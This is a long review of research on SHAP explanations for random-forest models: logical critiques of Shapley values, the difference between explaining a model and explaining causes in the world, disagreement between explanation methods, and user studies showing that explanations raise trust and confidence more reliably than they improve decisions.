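*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) bases another criticism on logic. It looks for sets of features that guarantee a prediction and from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one of these sets, and irrelevant otherwise. For example, if the factory raises an alarm only for hot machines with high vibration, a normal temperature guarantees that there will be no alarm, whatever the vibration, so temperature alone forms one such set. An alarm requires both readings, so its only such set contains both.

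An irrelevant feature can have the largest SHAP value. Suppose a system raises an alarm if its bypass switch is off and at least one of three sensors reports a fault, and that all 16 combinations are equally likely. On one machine, the switch is off and no sensor reports a fault, so the output is 0. The three sensor readings guarantee that output whatever the position of the switch, and any set of features that includes the switch must also include all three sensors to guarantee it. The switch is therefore irrelevant, but it has the largest SHAP value.

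| Part of the explanation | Value |
|---|---|
| Base value | 0.438 |
| Switch off | +0.266 |
| Each sensor without a fault | −0.234 |
| Output | 0 |

A plot sorted by absolute value would put the switch first. Marques-Silva and Huang give a similar example, a decision tree with four yes-or-no features in which the only irrelevant feature gets the largest absolute value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings can occur in functions with any number of yes-or-no features.

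These examples use independent features with equally likely values, so all three value functions agree. They can also occur in forests, because a single tree can represent the examples' functions. The proofs do not show how often they occur in forests trained on real data.

The objection only partly holds, because the switch's SHAP value is positive. A waterfall plot therefore correctly shows the switch pushing the output towards an alarm and the sensors outweighing it. The switch affects the expected output even though it does not have to be off for there to be no alarm. The objection is stronger when a chart shows absolute values, or when an operator reads the longest bar as the main reason for the outcome.

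Checking the sign of a SHAP value does not resolve every case. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a SHAP value of exactly zero while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. An operator who ignored the zero could overlook a reading that the prediction depends on. However, relevance is all or nothing, so it does not show how far a feature moves a probability, and a guarantee has to hold even for combinations of values that never occur in practice.

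The same paper proposes a different importance score that is consistent with which features are relevant to the prediction. The score can use the smallest sets of features that could reverse the prediction if changed, and it should be efficient to compute for decision trees. For larger models, finding these sets can require automated reasoning software. A smaller fix is to keep the SHAP values and add a sentence about which feature values are sufficient for the prediction, such as "with these three sensor readings, the switch makes no difference".

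### Causes in the model and in the world

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that an "explanation" in this field generally describes how a model works, not how the world works. Confusing the two can lead to harmful decisions.

Suppose technicians service half of the machines each week and choose the ones that sound worst. Of the serviced machines, 20% later fail, compared with 5% of the others. A forest trained on servicing records but not on sound has a base value of 0.125 and gives "recently serviced" a SHAP value of +0.075. Servicing could still be halving the risk for these machines, in which case 40% of them would have failed without it. A manager who concluded from the SHAP value that servicing causes failures, and stopped it, would then lower the forest's output for these machines from 0.20 to 0.05 but double their real risk.

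None of the five checks would reveal this mistake. The values add up, a new seed gives about the same result, and removing the feature makes the forest less accurate. Changing the value function doesn't help, because the values still describe the model. To learn what effect servicing has, the factory would need an experiment, such as servicing machines chosen at random, or a defensible account of how technicians choose which machines to service.

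### When methods disagree

Explanation methods often rank the features of the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. This figure does not measure how much methods for forests disagree, because some explanation methods use the gradient of a neural network and are not useful for a forest, whose output is flat between its steps.

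Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to different assumptions about what an absent feature means, what to compare the case with and which changes count as local. For example, LIME describes how the forest behaves near a case, while SHAP values describe a difference from an average, so both can be correct and still give different numbers for the same machine.

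Comparing methods that should agree is more informative. Kernel SHAP and the interventional tree explainer estimate the same values if they explain the same output with the same background rows. A difference larger than Kernel SHAP's sampling error points to a mistake in the setup or the code. Agreement confirms the calculation, but the assumptions that both methods share may still be unsuitable.

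If methods with different assumptions disagree, the choice between them should depend on the operator's question. Averaging their results or choosing the most plausible ranking only hides the disagreement. People can also manipulate explanations, so a plausible plot from someone with an interest in the outcome is weak evidence about the model.

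## Whether SHAP explanations raise understanding and trust

Researchers claim in many papers that applying SHAP to a random forest will help operators trust the model, but few test this with operators. Abdul Mutalib, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable Recursive Feature Elimination to detect Advanced Persistent Threats*, trained a forest to recognise attacks in network traffic. They write that SHAP "enhances trust in the detection system" because analysts can trace each alert to specific traffic behaviour. As evidence, they present the forest's accuracy, its speed and several SHAP plots, but they report no test with analysts.

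An analyst might have had reasons for caution. The forest was 99.97% accurate, but only 857 of the 504,473 test flows were attacks, so labelling every flow as normal would have been 99.83% accurate. The forest missed 110 of the attacks. The paper explains only one prediction in detail, and the forest classified that flow as normal with 100% confidence, so an analyst would not have had to judge it as an alert.

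Some papers acknowledge this gap. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* credits SHAP with making its models more transparent, but lists as a limitation that the researchers did not evaluate how clinicians understand or use the explanations.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to measure how often researchers test explanation methods with people. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, of which 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. After reading those 253, they counted 128 that had done so, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

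The true share is probably higher, because the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned "interviews with cardiologists". Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which Nauta and colleagues found that one in five involved users. But Suh and colleagues point out that even if their own count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%.

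The quality of the tests is also a problem. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously worse ones.

### Feeling of understanding and actual understanding

The fever-and-cough survey by Lundberg and colleagues tested how people think credit for a prediction should be fairly divided. It didn't test their understanding of a model, since the participants could see the whole tree. An operator who reads a forest's SHAP values can't see the trees and has to work out the model's behavior from those values.

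Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested how well people understand a random forest from SHAP explanations of its predictions. Participants played private lenders on a fictional loan site. A forest of 100 trees used seven features to predict whether each borrower would miss a payment, with 83% accuracy. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the forest's predictions. Red cells marked feature values that raised the predicted risk, and blue cells marked those that lowered it. Pointing at a cell showed its SHAP value in percentage points. Participants could also load more requests or invent one and see what the forest predicted.

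Forty people took part in video calls with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers did the study alone. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 and repeated the rating after each stage of the study. A rating of 4 meant they knew which features mattered more than others, and 7 meant they also knew the effects of individual values and how features interacted.

| Stage | With a moderator | Alone |
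|---|---|---|
| after seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| after exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| after writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| after taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| after seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked participants to place the forest's prediction for a loan request in one of five ranges, and two asked which of three requests had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. Participants with a moderator averaged 2.85 and those working alone averaged 2.66, so both groups did better than chance but still got most questions wrong.

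Psychologists call this pattern the illusion of explanatory depth. People believe they understand how something works, such as a bicycle, until they have to explain it or use their knowledge. Chromik and colleagues suspected that SHAP values encourage the illusion because a single number per feature hides the interactions between features. Six participants thought aloud while exploring the table. All realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some remembered a striking pattern, such as a high risk for self-employed people in rural areas, but overlooked another feature that contributed to it. Others assumed that a feature's effect always ran in one direction and called the model illogical when it did not.

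The effort participants put in made some difference. Those with a moderator spent an average of 9.8 minutes exploring the SHAP values, and those working alone spent 3.8. The moderated participants came closer to the forest's predictions in the test and were less confident in their answers. Writing down an explanation also lowered their ratings significantly, but most of the crowd workers noticed the gaps in their understanding only when they saw their results.

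The study does not prove that SHAP values caused the illusion. The crowd workers already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanation. Everyone who took the test had seen SHAP values, so some of the improvement over guessing may have come from the predictions alone. The test also covered the whole model, and an operator might understand the explanation of one loan well without being able to predict the next. The drop in the ratings is still a reason to distrust any study that relies only on people's own ratings of their understanding.

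Experience with machine learning does not remove the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP with a boosted-tree model, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature and can therefore be plotted directly.

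The researchers had planted several faults in the data. For instance, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as careless handling of missing values might do. This produced a suspicious jump in the predictions at that age.

| Planted fault | Data scientists who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| average age filled in for some high earners | 4 |
| two features that both recorded education | 3 |
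| working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| one type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

On average, about three quarters of the participants therefore missed each fault. Even so, they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user compared average incomes by age, found the same pattern as in the SHAP plot and concluded, "All's good!" But the comparison used the same faulty data as the model, so it could not have revealed the fault.

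Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names to make the least important features look most important. These participants were less confident in the model, as they should have been. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they considered the model about as ready for use as the others did. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as highly ready for use, and few mentioned any suspicions.

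The SHAP users read their plots less accurately than the GAM users, felt less confident about them and found the task more demanding. Some of this may be because the SHAP values were in log-odds. One data scientist in the first study accepted the values as sensible but admitted not fully understanding what they were. A random forest's SHAP values are in probabilities, which may be easier to read.

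### What people say about trust

Clinicians mostly speak favourably of SHAP explanations when researchers ask about them. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and one other internist in Germany. A random forest had estimated from seven blood measurements how likely a patient's heart failure was to worsen soon. Each participant saw three explanations of the same prediction: a SHAP bar chart, a table of changed measurements that would alter the prediction (counterfactuals), and a simple rule that was enough to produce the prediction (an anchor).

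Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, mostly because its chart gave a quick overview. Eleven said SHAP helped them trust the prediction or judge when to trust it, and four were critical. Twelve said the same of the counterfactuals, so SHAP was the most popular explanation but not clearly the best for trust.

The participants' reasons are more worrying than the counts. Ten liked that the SHAP chart agreed with their own clinical judgement. One cardiologist would have named the same blood marker as the most important "at first glance". Such agreement can be a sensible check on a model, but it can also make a wrong prediction look convincing if the chart shows a familiar reason for it. Nine participants thought they could learn something about the prediction's accuracy from the chart, but SHAP values contain no information about accuracy.

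Haas and colleagues trained the forest on only 173 observations and considered it unsuitable for clinical use. Participants saw one patient and one SHAP chart, so the interviews could not test whether the chart would help them distinguish good predictions from bad ones. One of the two interviewers had helped develop the system, which may have made participants more polite about it. Several participants said they would come to trust such a system only through long use.

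Other studies provide even weaker evidence. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP "increases trust" in the prediction. The statement was leading, and the survey did not compare the report with a prediction shown without one. The cardiologists were also not rating SHAP values alone, because the system that produced the reports combined SHAP with a language model. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP explanations, with average scores from 3.60 to 4.60, but the paper cautions against treating these scores as evidence of clinical benefit.

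Larger collections of studies suggest a weaker effect than such surveys do. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate in their abstract, but it is weak on the scale they use in the paper, where moderate correlations start at 0.3. Differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.19 squared).

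The correlation also varied widely between studies. Atf and Lewis estimated that 78% of this variation was due to real differences between the studies rather than chance. Based on their figures, the correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to just under 0.4. Thirty of the studies used methods such as SHAP and LIME, but the average covers all types of explanation. The correlation also does not show that explanations raise trust, because people who already trust a system may judge its explanations more kindly.

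### How far people follow the advice

A common measure of behaviour is the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves from their first answer towards the system's:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood for an operation, the system recommends six, and the surgeon then orders four. The weight of advice is (4 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the surgeon ignored the advice and 1 if the surgeon adopted it completely. If the original plan already equals the advice, the measure is undefined.

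*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine*, studied this kind of acceptance. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about patients before and after receiving computer advice. The advice was a result alone, a result with SHAP values, or a result with SHAP values and a written clinical interpretation. Each form had six cases, and the researchers balanced the order so that it wouldn't favour any form. The table shows the average weight of advice by seniority.

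| Participants | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| fellows (training in a subspecialty) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| residents (training in a specialty) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Averaged over everyone, the weight was roughly 0.5 without SHAP values, 0.6 with them, and 0.7 with the clinical text as well, so acceptance rose moderately at each step. The rise was largest among the faculty, who went from following about a third of the advice to almost three quarters. Judging from the published averages, there were only 11 faculty and nine fellows, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Among the fellows, the differences between the three forms were not statistically significant.

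A higher weight of advice is good only if the advice is good. In the earlier example, the surgeon's weight of advice is 0.5 regardless of how much blood the patient needs. If the patient needs six units, the surgeon's change of mind reduces the error from four units to two. If the patient needs only two units, the same change increases the error from zero to two.

The trial measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, and its averages do not separate right advice from wrong. The results therefore cannot show whether the SHAP values helped the doctors rely on the system appropriately or only made them more likely to follow its advice, right or wrong. To find out, a trial would need to include cases where the advice is known to be wrong and average them separately.

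### More detail, more trust

The doctors may have accepted more advice because they examined the SHAP values and found the reasons sound, or because the fuller display impressed them. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) show through an experiment that the second explanation is realistic.

In one study, 83 participants judged whether eight law candidates would pass the bar exam, which is required to practise law in the United States. They could use a model that predicted every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted that everyone would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a few facts about the model's origin, including the name of a prestigious university. A second group also saw statistics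 about the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this plus profiles of three similar candidates and charts of the candidate's scores.

All the added information was correct, but none of it revealed how the model made its decisions. It still made the model more persuasive:

- On the trust questionnaire, the group with the most information averaged 25.3 points and the group with the least 16.8.
- The group with the most information agreed with 82.6% of the predictions, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups.
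- When people in that group made a mistake, they were following the model 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% in the other groups.

Twelve of the 28 participants in the group with the least information reported a problem with race or gender in the predictions. Fewer did so in the groups with more information. No participant worked out the model's rule.

Correll and colleagues deliberately left feature importance out of the experiment because it would have revealed what the model relied on, so the experiment did not test SHAP. Interventional SHAP values would have attributed the model's predictions entirely to race and gender, and not at all to grades or test scores, and many participants would presumably have noticed. But if irrelevant charts can raise trust this much, a rise in trust after developers add a SHAP plot does not show that operators used the information in it.

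A stricter test would compare real SHAP plots with plots that look the same but contain meaningless values. The survey by Kaur and colleagues came close to this by rearranging the feature names. The meaningless plots reduced people's confidence in the model, so the content mattered to some extent, but they did not make people less willing to deploy it. In the earlier interviews, some participants trusted SHAP because the software was public and popular.

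### When ratings and behaviour diverge

Questionnaires can be a poor substitute for measuring behaviour, because the two are sometimes only loosely linked. In the blood-product trial, doctors who gave higher ratings for trust, satisfaction and usability also tended to accept more advice. But among the 20 doctors in surgical departments, trust scores rose by about 16% when SHAP values were added, from 25.1 to 29.0, while the weight of advice hardly changed, from 0.48 to 0.50. With the clinical text, the trust score reached 30.9 and the weight of advice 0.58. Only the differences in trust were statistically significant, although a group of 20 may be too small to reveal a modest change in behaviour.

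In another experiment, by Nagendran and colleagues, clinicians' ratings of how useful they found explanations did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them (cited in Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025). A clinician may rate an explanation as useful but ignore it, or be influenced by one without noticing.

Ratings can also stay the same while reliance gets worse. In Johnson (2026), *Raising the Stakes*, 52 people diagnosed an invented disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks. An AI system gave them advice without explanations, and its advice was wrong for 12 of the 40 pictures. Some participants believed they could lose a £4.50 bonus and that the disease was life-threatening. For the others, the bonus was £1.50 and the disease was mild.

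The median trust score was 3.38 in both groups, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown how their behavior differed. The group with more at stake took longer to decide but followed wrong advice more often.

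## Whether SHAP explanations improve operators' decisions

To test whether SHAP explanations improve decisions, researchers have to compare people who see a prediction and its explanation with people who see only the prediction. Otherwise any benefit could come from the prediction. In a study by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery better with a SHAP-based system than from the patient data alone. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* that the anaesthetists never worked with the predictions alone, so the result gives no evidence about whether the explanations helped.

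Studies of whether explanations improve decisions also need a realistic task. In the loan study by Chromik and colleagues, participants had to guess the random forest's output, which operators don't do in their jobs. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at guessing a model's output did not predict success at the real decision.

### Judging a forest's alerts

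In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested whether SHAP values help people tell correct alerts from false alarms. In their first experiment, 102 undergraduates in a machine-learning course judged the output of a random forest that used five features to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The forest had classified every person shown as a high earner, and the students had to decide whether it was right. They saw ten cases twice, first with the person's details, the forest's probability and the base value, and then with exact SHAP values from the tree explainer as well.

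The students were right 59% of the time without the SHAP values and 61% of the time with them. This difference was not statistically significant, and a further test on the 978 pairs of answers indicated that the true difference was smaller than five percentage points. The experiment therefore had enough data to rule out a large benefit in this task, but it may have missed a small one, because people who have already given an answer tend to keep it. On a separate set of alerts, the students reported about the same mental effort with SHAP values (4.81 on a nine-point scale) as without them (4.74).

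The second experiment avoided that problem by showing each case to a participant only once, either with SHAP values or without. The 57 participants, mostly graduate and doctoral students, judged another forest's predictions, based on 13 features, of whether pupils would pass mathematics. Again, SHAP values made no significant difference, but this result is much less precise. For an explanation that neither matched nor contradicted people's intuitions, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of a right answer ran from about half to 2.6 times the odds without SHAP values. For someone who is right 60% of the time without them, that range corresponds to being right 42% to 80% of the time with them.

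The SHAP values did affect how people reasoned. When judging one pupil, 2 of 20 participants without SHAP values mentioned absences, compared with 11 of 29 who saw that absences had a large SHAP value. In the first experiment, some groups wrote that they adjusted the forest's probability when the reasons for it seemed wrong. One group thought a probability was too low because a capital gain had reduced it. That adjustment could have been a mistake, because small capital gains also lower the output of the boosted model in SHAP's own tutorial.

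Burkart, Robert and Huber (2020), in *Are you sure?*, obtained a more favourable result with a forest that predicted a number instead of a class. They asked 80 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, in four groups of 20, to estimate five pupils' final grades, from 0 to 20, using 14 facts about each pupil. For each pupil, the workers made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate.

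| Advice | Average error before | Average error after | Share of the distance moved towards the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear regression, with the features that mattered | 6.48 | 5.12 | 0.59 |
| random forest alone | 6.32 | 4.51 | 0.42 |
| random forest with a local explanation | 6.01 | 3.70 | 0.56 |
| random forest with a global explanation | 6.12 | 3.93 | 0.55 |

The local explanation used LIME, not SHAP, to highlight the characteristics that mattered most for one pupil. The global explanation showed three representative pupils with their LIME explanations.

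The group with local explanations ended 0.81 grade points closer to the truth than the group with the random forest alone. But it had started 0.31 points closer, and the p-value of 0.038 came from a one-sided test, so the difference would not have been significant in the usual two-sided test. The advantage of the global explanation was not significant even in a one-sided test.

The workers probably improved by following the forest's advice more, without getting better at judging it. The forest's average error was 2.90, so someone who always copied its advice would probably have done better than any of the four groups.

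### Fraud analysts and realistic costs

Professional fraud analysts are closer to the operators that SHAP explanations are meant for. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three of them review real online purchases that a deployed model had scored. The analysts saw the purchase data alone, the data and the model's score, or the data, the score and an explanation. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, which uses Saabas's one-order shortcut.

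The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the data. Adding the score made them faster and much less accurate. Adding an explanation to the score recovered part of the lost accuracy. A developer who compared only the last two conditions would conclude that SHAP works and miss that the analysts were more accurate without the model.

Amarasinghe and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first study, repeated it with the same merchant and analysts under conditions closer to the analysts' real work.

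| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud in the sample | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Main measure | accuracy | revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Choices | accept or reject | accept, reject or escalate |
| Sham explanations | none | random and irrelevant ones |
| Reviews per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |

The merchant's random forest gives each purchase a score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves purchases that score below 500, which make up 82.1% of the total, and rejects the 3.2% with the highest scores. Analysts mainly review those in between, from 500 to 617. In this range, the score does little to separate fraud from honest purchases, so the SHAP values that explain it may not help much either.

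A balanced sample can make a harmful explanation look useful. Suppose an explanation makes analysts more suspicious, so that they catch 70% of frauds instead of 60% but block 15% of honest purchases instead of 10%. In a sample with 50% fraud, their accuracy rises from 75% to 77.5%. At the actual fraud rate of 15%, it falls from 85.5% to 82.75%.

Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally expensive. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used a measure that they call percent dollar regret:

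regret = (losses from blocked honest purchases + losses from approved frauds) / possible revenue

The losses depend on the value of the purchase. Blocking an honest customer may lose the merchant this sale and later ones, while approving a fraud costs the merchant the goods, a surcharge and possibly penalties. Suppose that blocking an honest purchase costs its price and that the possible revenue is $10,000. An analyst who wrongly blocks one $1,000 purchase has a regret of 10%, while one who wrongly blocks three $50 purchases makes more mistakes but has a regret of only 1.5%.

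With these changes, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three explanation methods was useful. They changed several parts of the design at once, so the comparison does not show which change reversed the result. Both studies also used the same three analysts. The 500 reviews per condition cover many kinds of purchase, but they provide little evidence of how other analysts would respond.

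### Eight kinds of Shapley value in 3,735 reviews

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, asked whether a different value function would help. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases, about 100 each. The cases came from five data sets, which covered fraud, two kinds of credit risk, income and the health of pregnant women. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a LightGBM boosted-tree model on each data set.

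Participants saw the model's risk score, how it compared with other scores, and the case's data. In most reviews they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short sentences based on them, for example that the person's age was high. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The researchers used eight value functions, but the display looked the same for all of them and participants did not know which one was used.

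The table shows the results as odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no change from a review without an explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average over all explanations.

| How the value function fills in unknown features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete background rows (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| each feature drawn separately from the data | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
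| values that fit the known features (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| all possible values equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| every feature set to its average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| every feature set to zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| altered versions of the case with another prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| only rows with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the accuracy ratios differed significantly from 1, and no value function reliably shortened the slowest reviews. Setting unknown features to zero made a typical review 16% slower. The professionals were no more accurate than the other participants.

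These results make a substantial improvement in accuracy from interventional values unlikely, but some of the other explanations could still have a moderate benefit. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio with interventional values is 0.53 to 1.09. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with one could be anywhere from 61% to 77%. For features drawn separately, the range would be 71% to 84%.

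The effect on confidence was clearer. All eight odds ratios were above 1, and conditional values had the highest, 1.58. If participants felt strongly confident in 40% of cases without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to about 51%. Setting features to their averages and using altered versions of the case had similar effects.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues think this gap between confidence and accuracy creates a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine uncritically. Their results fit that concern but do not establish it, because people can become more confident without following more wrong advice. Participants were much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth (odds ratio 0.19). They may have relied on the model's wrong scores, or the cases the model scored badly may also have been hard for people. Extra confidence could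 do harm in either case. In a fraud team like the one Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, analysts who feel sure of a wrong decision have less reason to escalate it.

#### Quality scores and what people found clear

Developers often choose between explanation methods with automatic quality scores, because these require no participants. One common score measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as features are removed, starting with those that have the largest SHAP values. Explanations computed by setting unknown features to zero did best on this test, but participants found them the most confusing. Explanations computed using only rows with outputs in a chosen range did best on three other scores, including sparsity (how concentrated the credit is on a few features), but participants also rated them as confusing.

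Across individual cases, none of the scores was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and participants were less confident when explanations were sparser. This was an imperfect test of sparsity because the chart always had four bars, so a sparser explanation did not give people less to read.

#### How far this applies to random forests

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did not test a random forest. The type of model probably matters little to someone reading a four-bar chart, and their results agree with those of two studies that did use forests, one by Weerts and colleagues and one by Amarasinghe and colleagues.

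The evidence that interventional values raise confidence is weak, since the ratio of 1.11 has an interval from 0.87 to 1.42. The tree explainer cannot compute the conditional values that raised confidence most. Using a single row of feature averages as background data would reproduce one of the other versions that raised confidence, but it is a poor choice for a forest. The study did not include path-dependent values.

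The explanations were also less exact than a tree explainer's, because a neural network estimated all the Shapley values so that each method would run equally fast. Its top feature matched that of a much slower reference calculation in about 80% of cases for interventional values, 63% for conditional values, and 53% for altered versions of the case. Exact values might have helped people more. But participants became more confident with two methods whose top feature was often wrong, so a rise in confidence is a poor sign that an explanation is correct.

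Oliveira e Silva and colleagues balanced the cases around the models' decision thresholds and measured accuracy without accounting for costs. Amarasinghe and colleagues had criticised similar simplifications in the earlier fraud study.

### Explanations that change people's beliefs

An explanation can also make decisions worse. In *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), 607 people played an investment game for real money. In each round, players saw ten characteristics of a borrower, such as patience and competitiveness, and decided whether to invest. They doubled their stake if the borrower repaid it and lost it otherwise. After ten rounds alone, they played 20 rounds with predictions from a boosted-tree model. About half also saw LIME explanations, drawn as red and green bars much like those in a SHAP plot. Everyone then played ten more rounds without help.

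| | Before | With the model | Afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| predictions with explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The table shows how often players made the more profitable choice. The two groups started out equal, but the group with explanations did significantly worse in both later stages. Bauer and colleagues report in their supplement that the model was correct for 69.8% of the borrowers, so both groups would have done better by always following it.

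Most of the damage involved very competitive borrowers. The explanations showed high competitiveness as strong evidence against repayment, which many players already believed. When the model nevertheless predicted that such a borrower would repay, players with explanations rejected its advice 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for players without them. Nearly all of these predictions were correct. The players had in effect counted competitiveness twice, since the prediction already accounted for it. An operator can make the same mistake with a SHAP plot by treating a long bar as a further reason to doubt the prediction.

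In the second experiment, which used SHAP values, 153 experts from the German property industry estimated prices per square metre for flats that differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. Before and after the main task, they stated how much they thought each characteristic raised or lowered the price.

Experts who saw predictions with SHAP values changed these beliefs by an average of €299, compared with €165 for those who saw predictions alone and €166 for those who had no help. The SHAP group's beliefs moved towards the SHAP values, about 50% more strongly when the values supported what the expert already thought. This difference did not appear for beliefs that experts held with little confidence.

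These shifts help only if the SHAP values describe both the market and the model. Experts who mistake a SHAP value for a characteristic's real effect may carry the error into work that doesn't involve the model. Bauer and colleagues found that the changed beliefs affected decisions in related areas.

### Explanations that people barely read

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found by accident that explanations can get very little attention. Their participants predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw a system's suggestion and could change their answer. In one round, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in the explanation of one case. Among participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on their final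 decision.

The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest case, where the system agreed with every participant's first answer, so nobody had much reason to read on. People generally spent about half as long on the second decision when the system agreed with them. Most were also taking the task seriously, since they were right 65.5% of the time before the suggestion and 72.3% after it, about the same as the system's 73%.

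When the system disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Longer explanations made people more likely to switch, but not always better at choosing when to switch. Among participants with no AI experience, those who read text explanations switched 77% of the time when the system was right and 73% when it was wrong.

However, the comparison between formats is weak. The text explanations and bar charts, which used SHAP values, came from a second round of the study with a different system. The condition without explanations came from the first round, in which the researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance. Some of the difference in switching may therefore be due to differences between the systems or the participants.

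### A gain on security alerts

Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, report one of the largest improvements. They built an assistant that learns which groups of features are useful for investigating a network alert, and tested it with 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Participants classified four alerts using all the features, and four similar alerts using only the features that the assistant had selected for each one. SHAP values from the tree explainer showed how each feature counted for or against each type of attack.

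Participants' accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, exceeding the 75% accuracy of the assistant's own classifications. Their average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds.

Participants had explanations in both conditions and reported using them about equally (4.06 and 4.19 out of 5), so this gain should not be attributed to SHAP. The main difference was the number of features they had to look at. When participants could switch between the selected features and the full set, their accuracy returned to 65.4%, but this condition always came last, so they may have been tired.

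The sample was also very small. The percentages correspond to 34 and 45 correct answers out of 52. Each participant saw only one false alarm per condition, and seven of the 11 additional correct answers came from those cases. Security analysts, who know which features to look at, might benefit less. Participants trusted the explanations slightly less in the condition where they answered most accurately (4.95 compared with 5.23).

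### Why the benefits are so hard to find

People may take any explanation, whatever its content, as a sign that the system is competent. This would explain why confidence can rise when accuracy doesn't, and why inexperienced participants followed well-explained suggestions almost as often when the suggestions were wrong as when they were right. Spillner and colleagues compare this to how people notice that a chatbot has given a source but don't open it.

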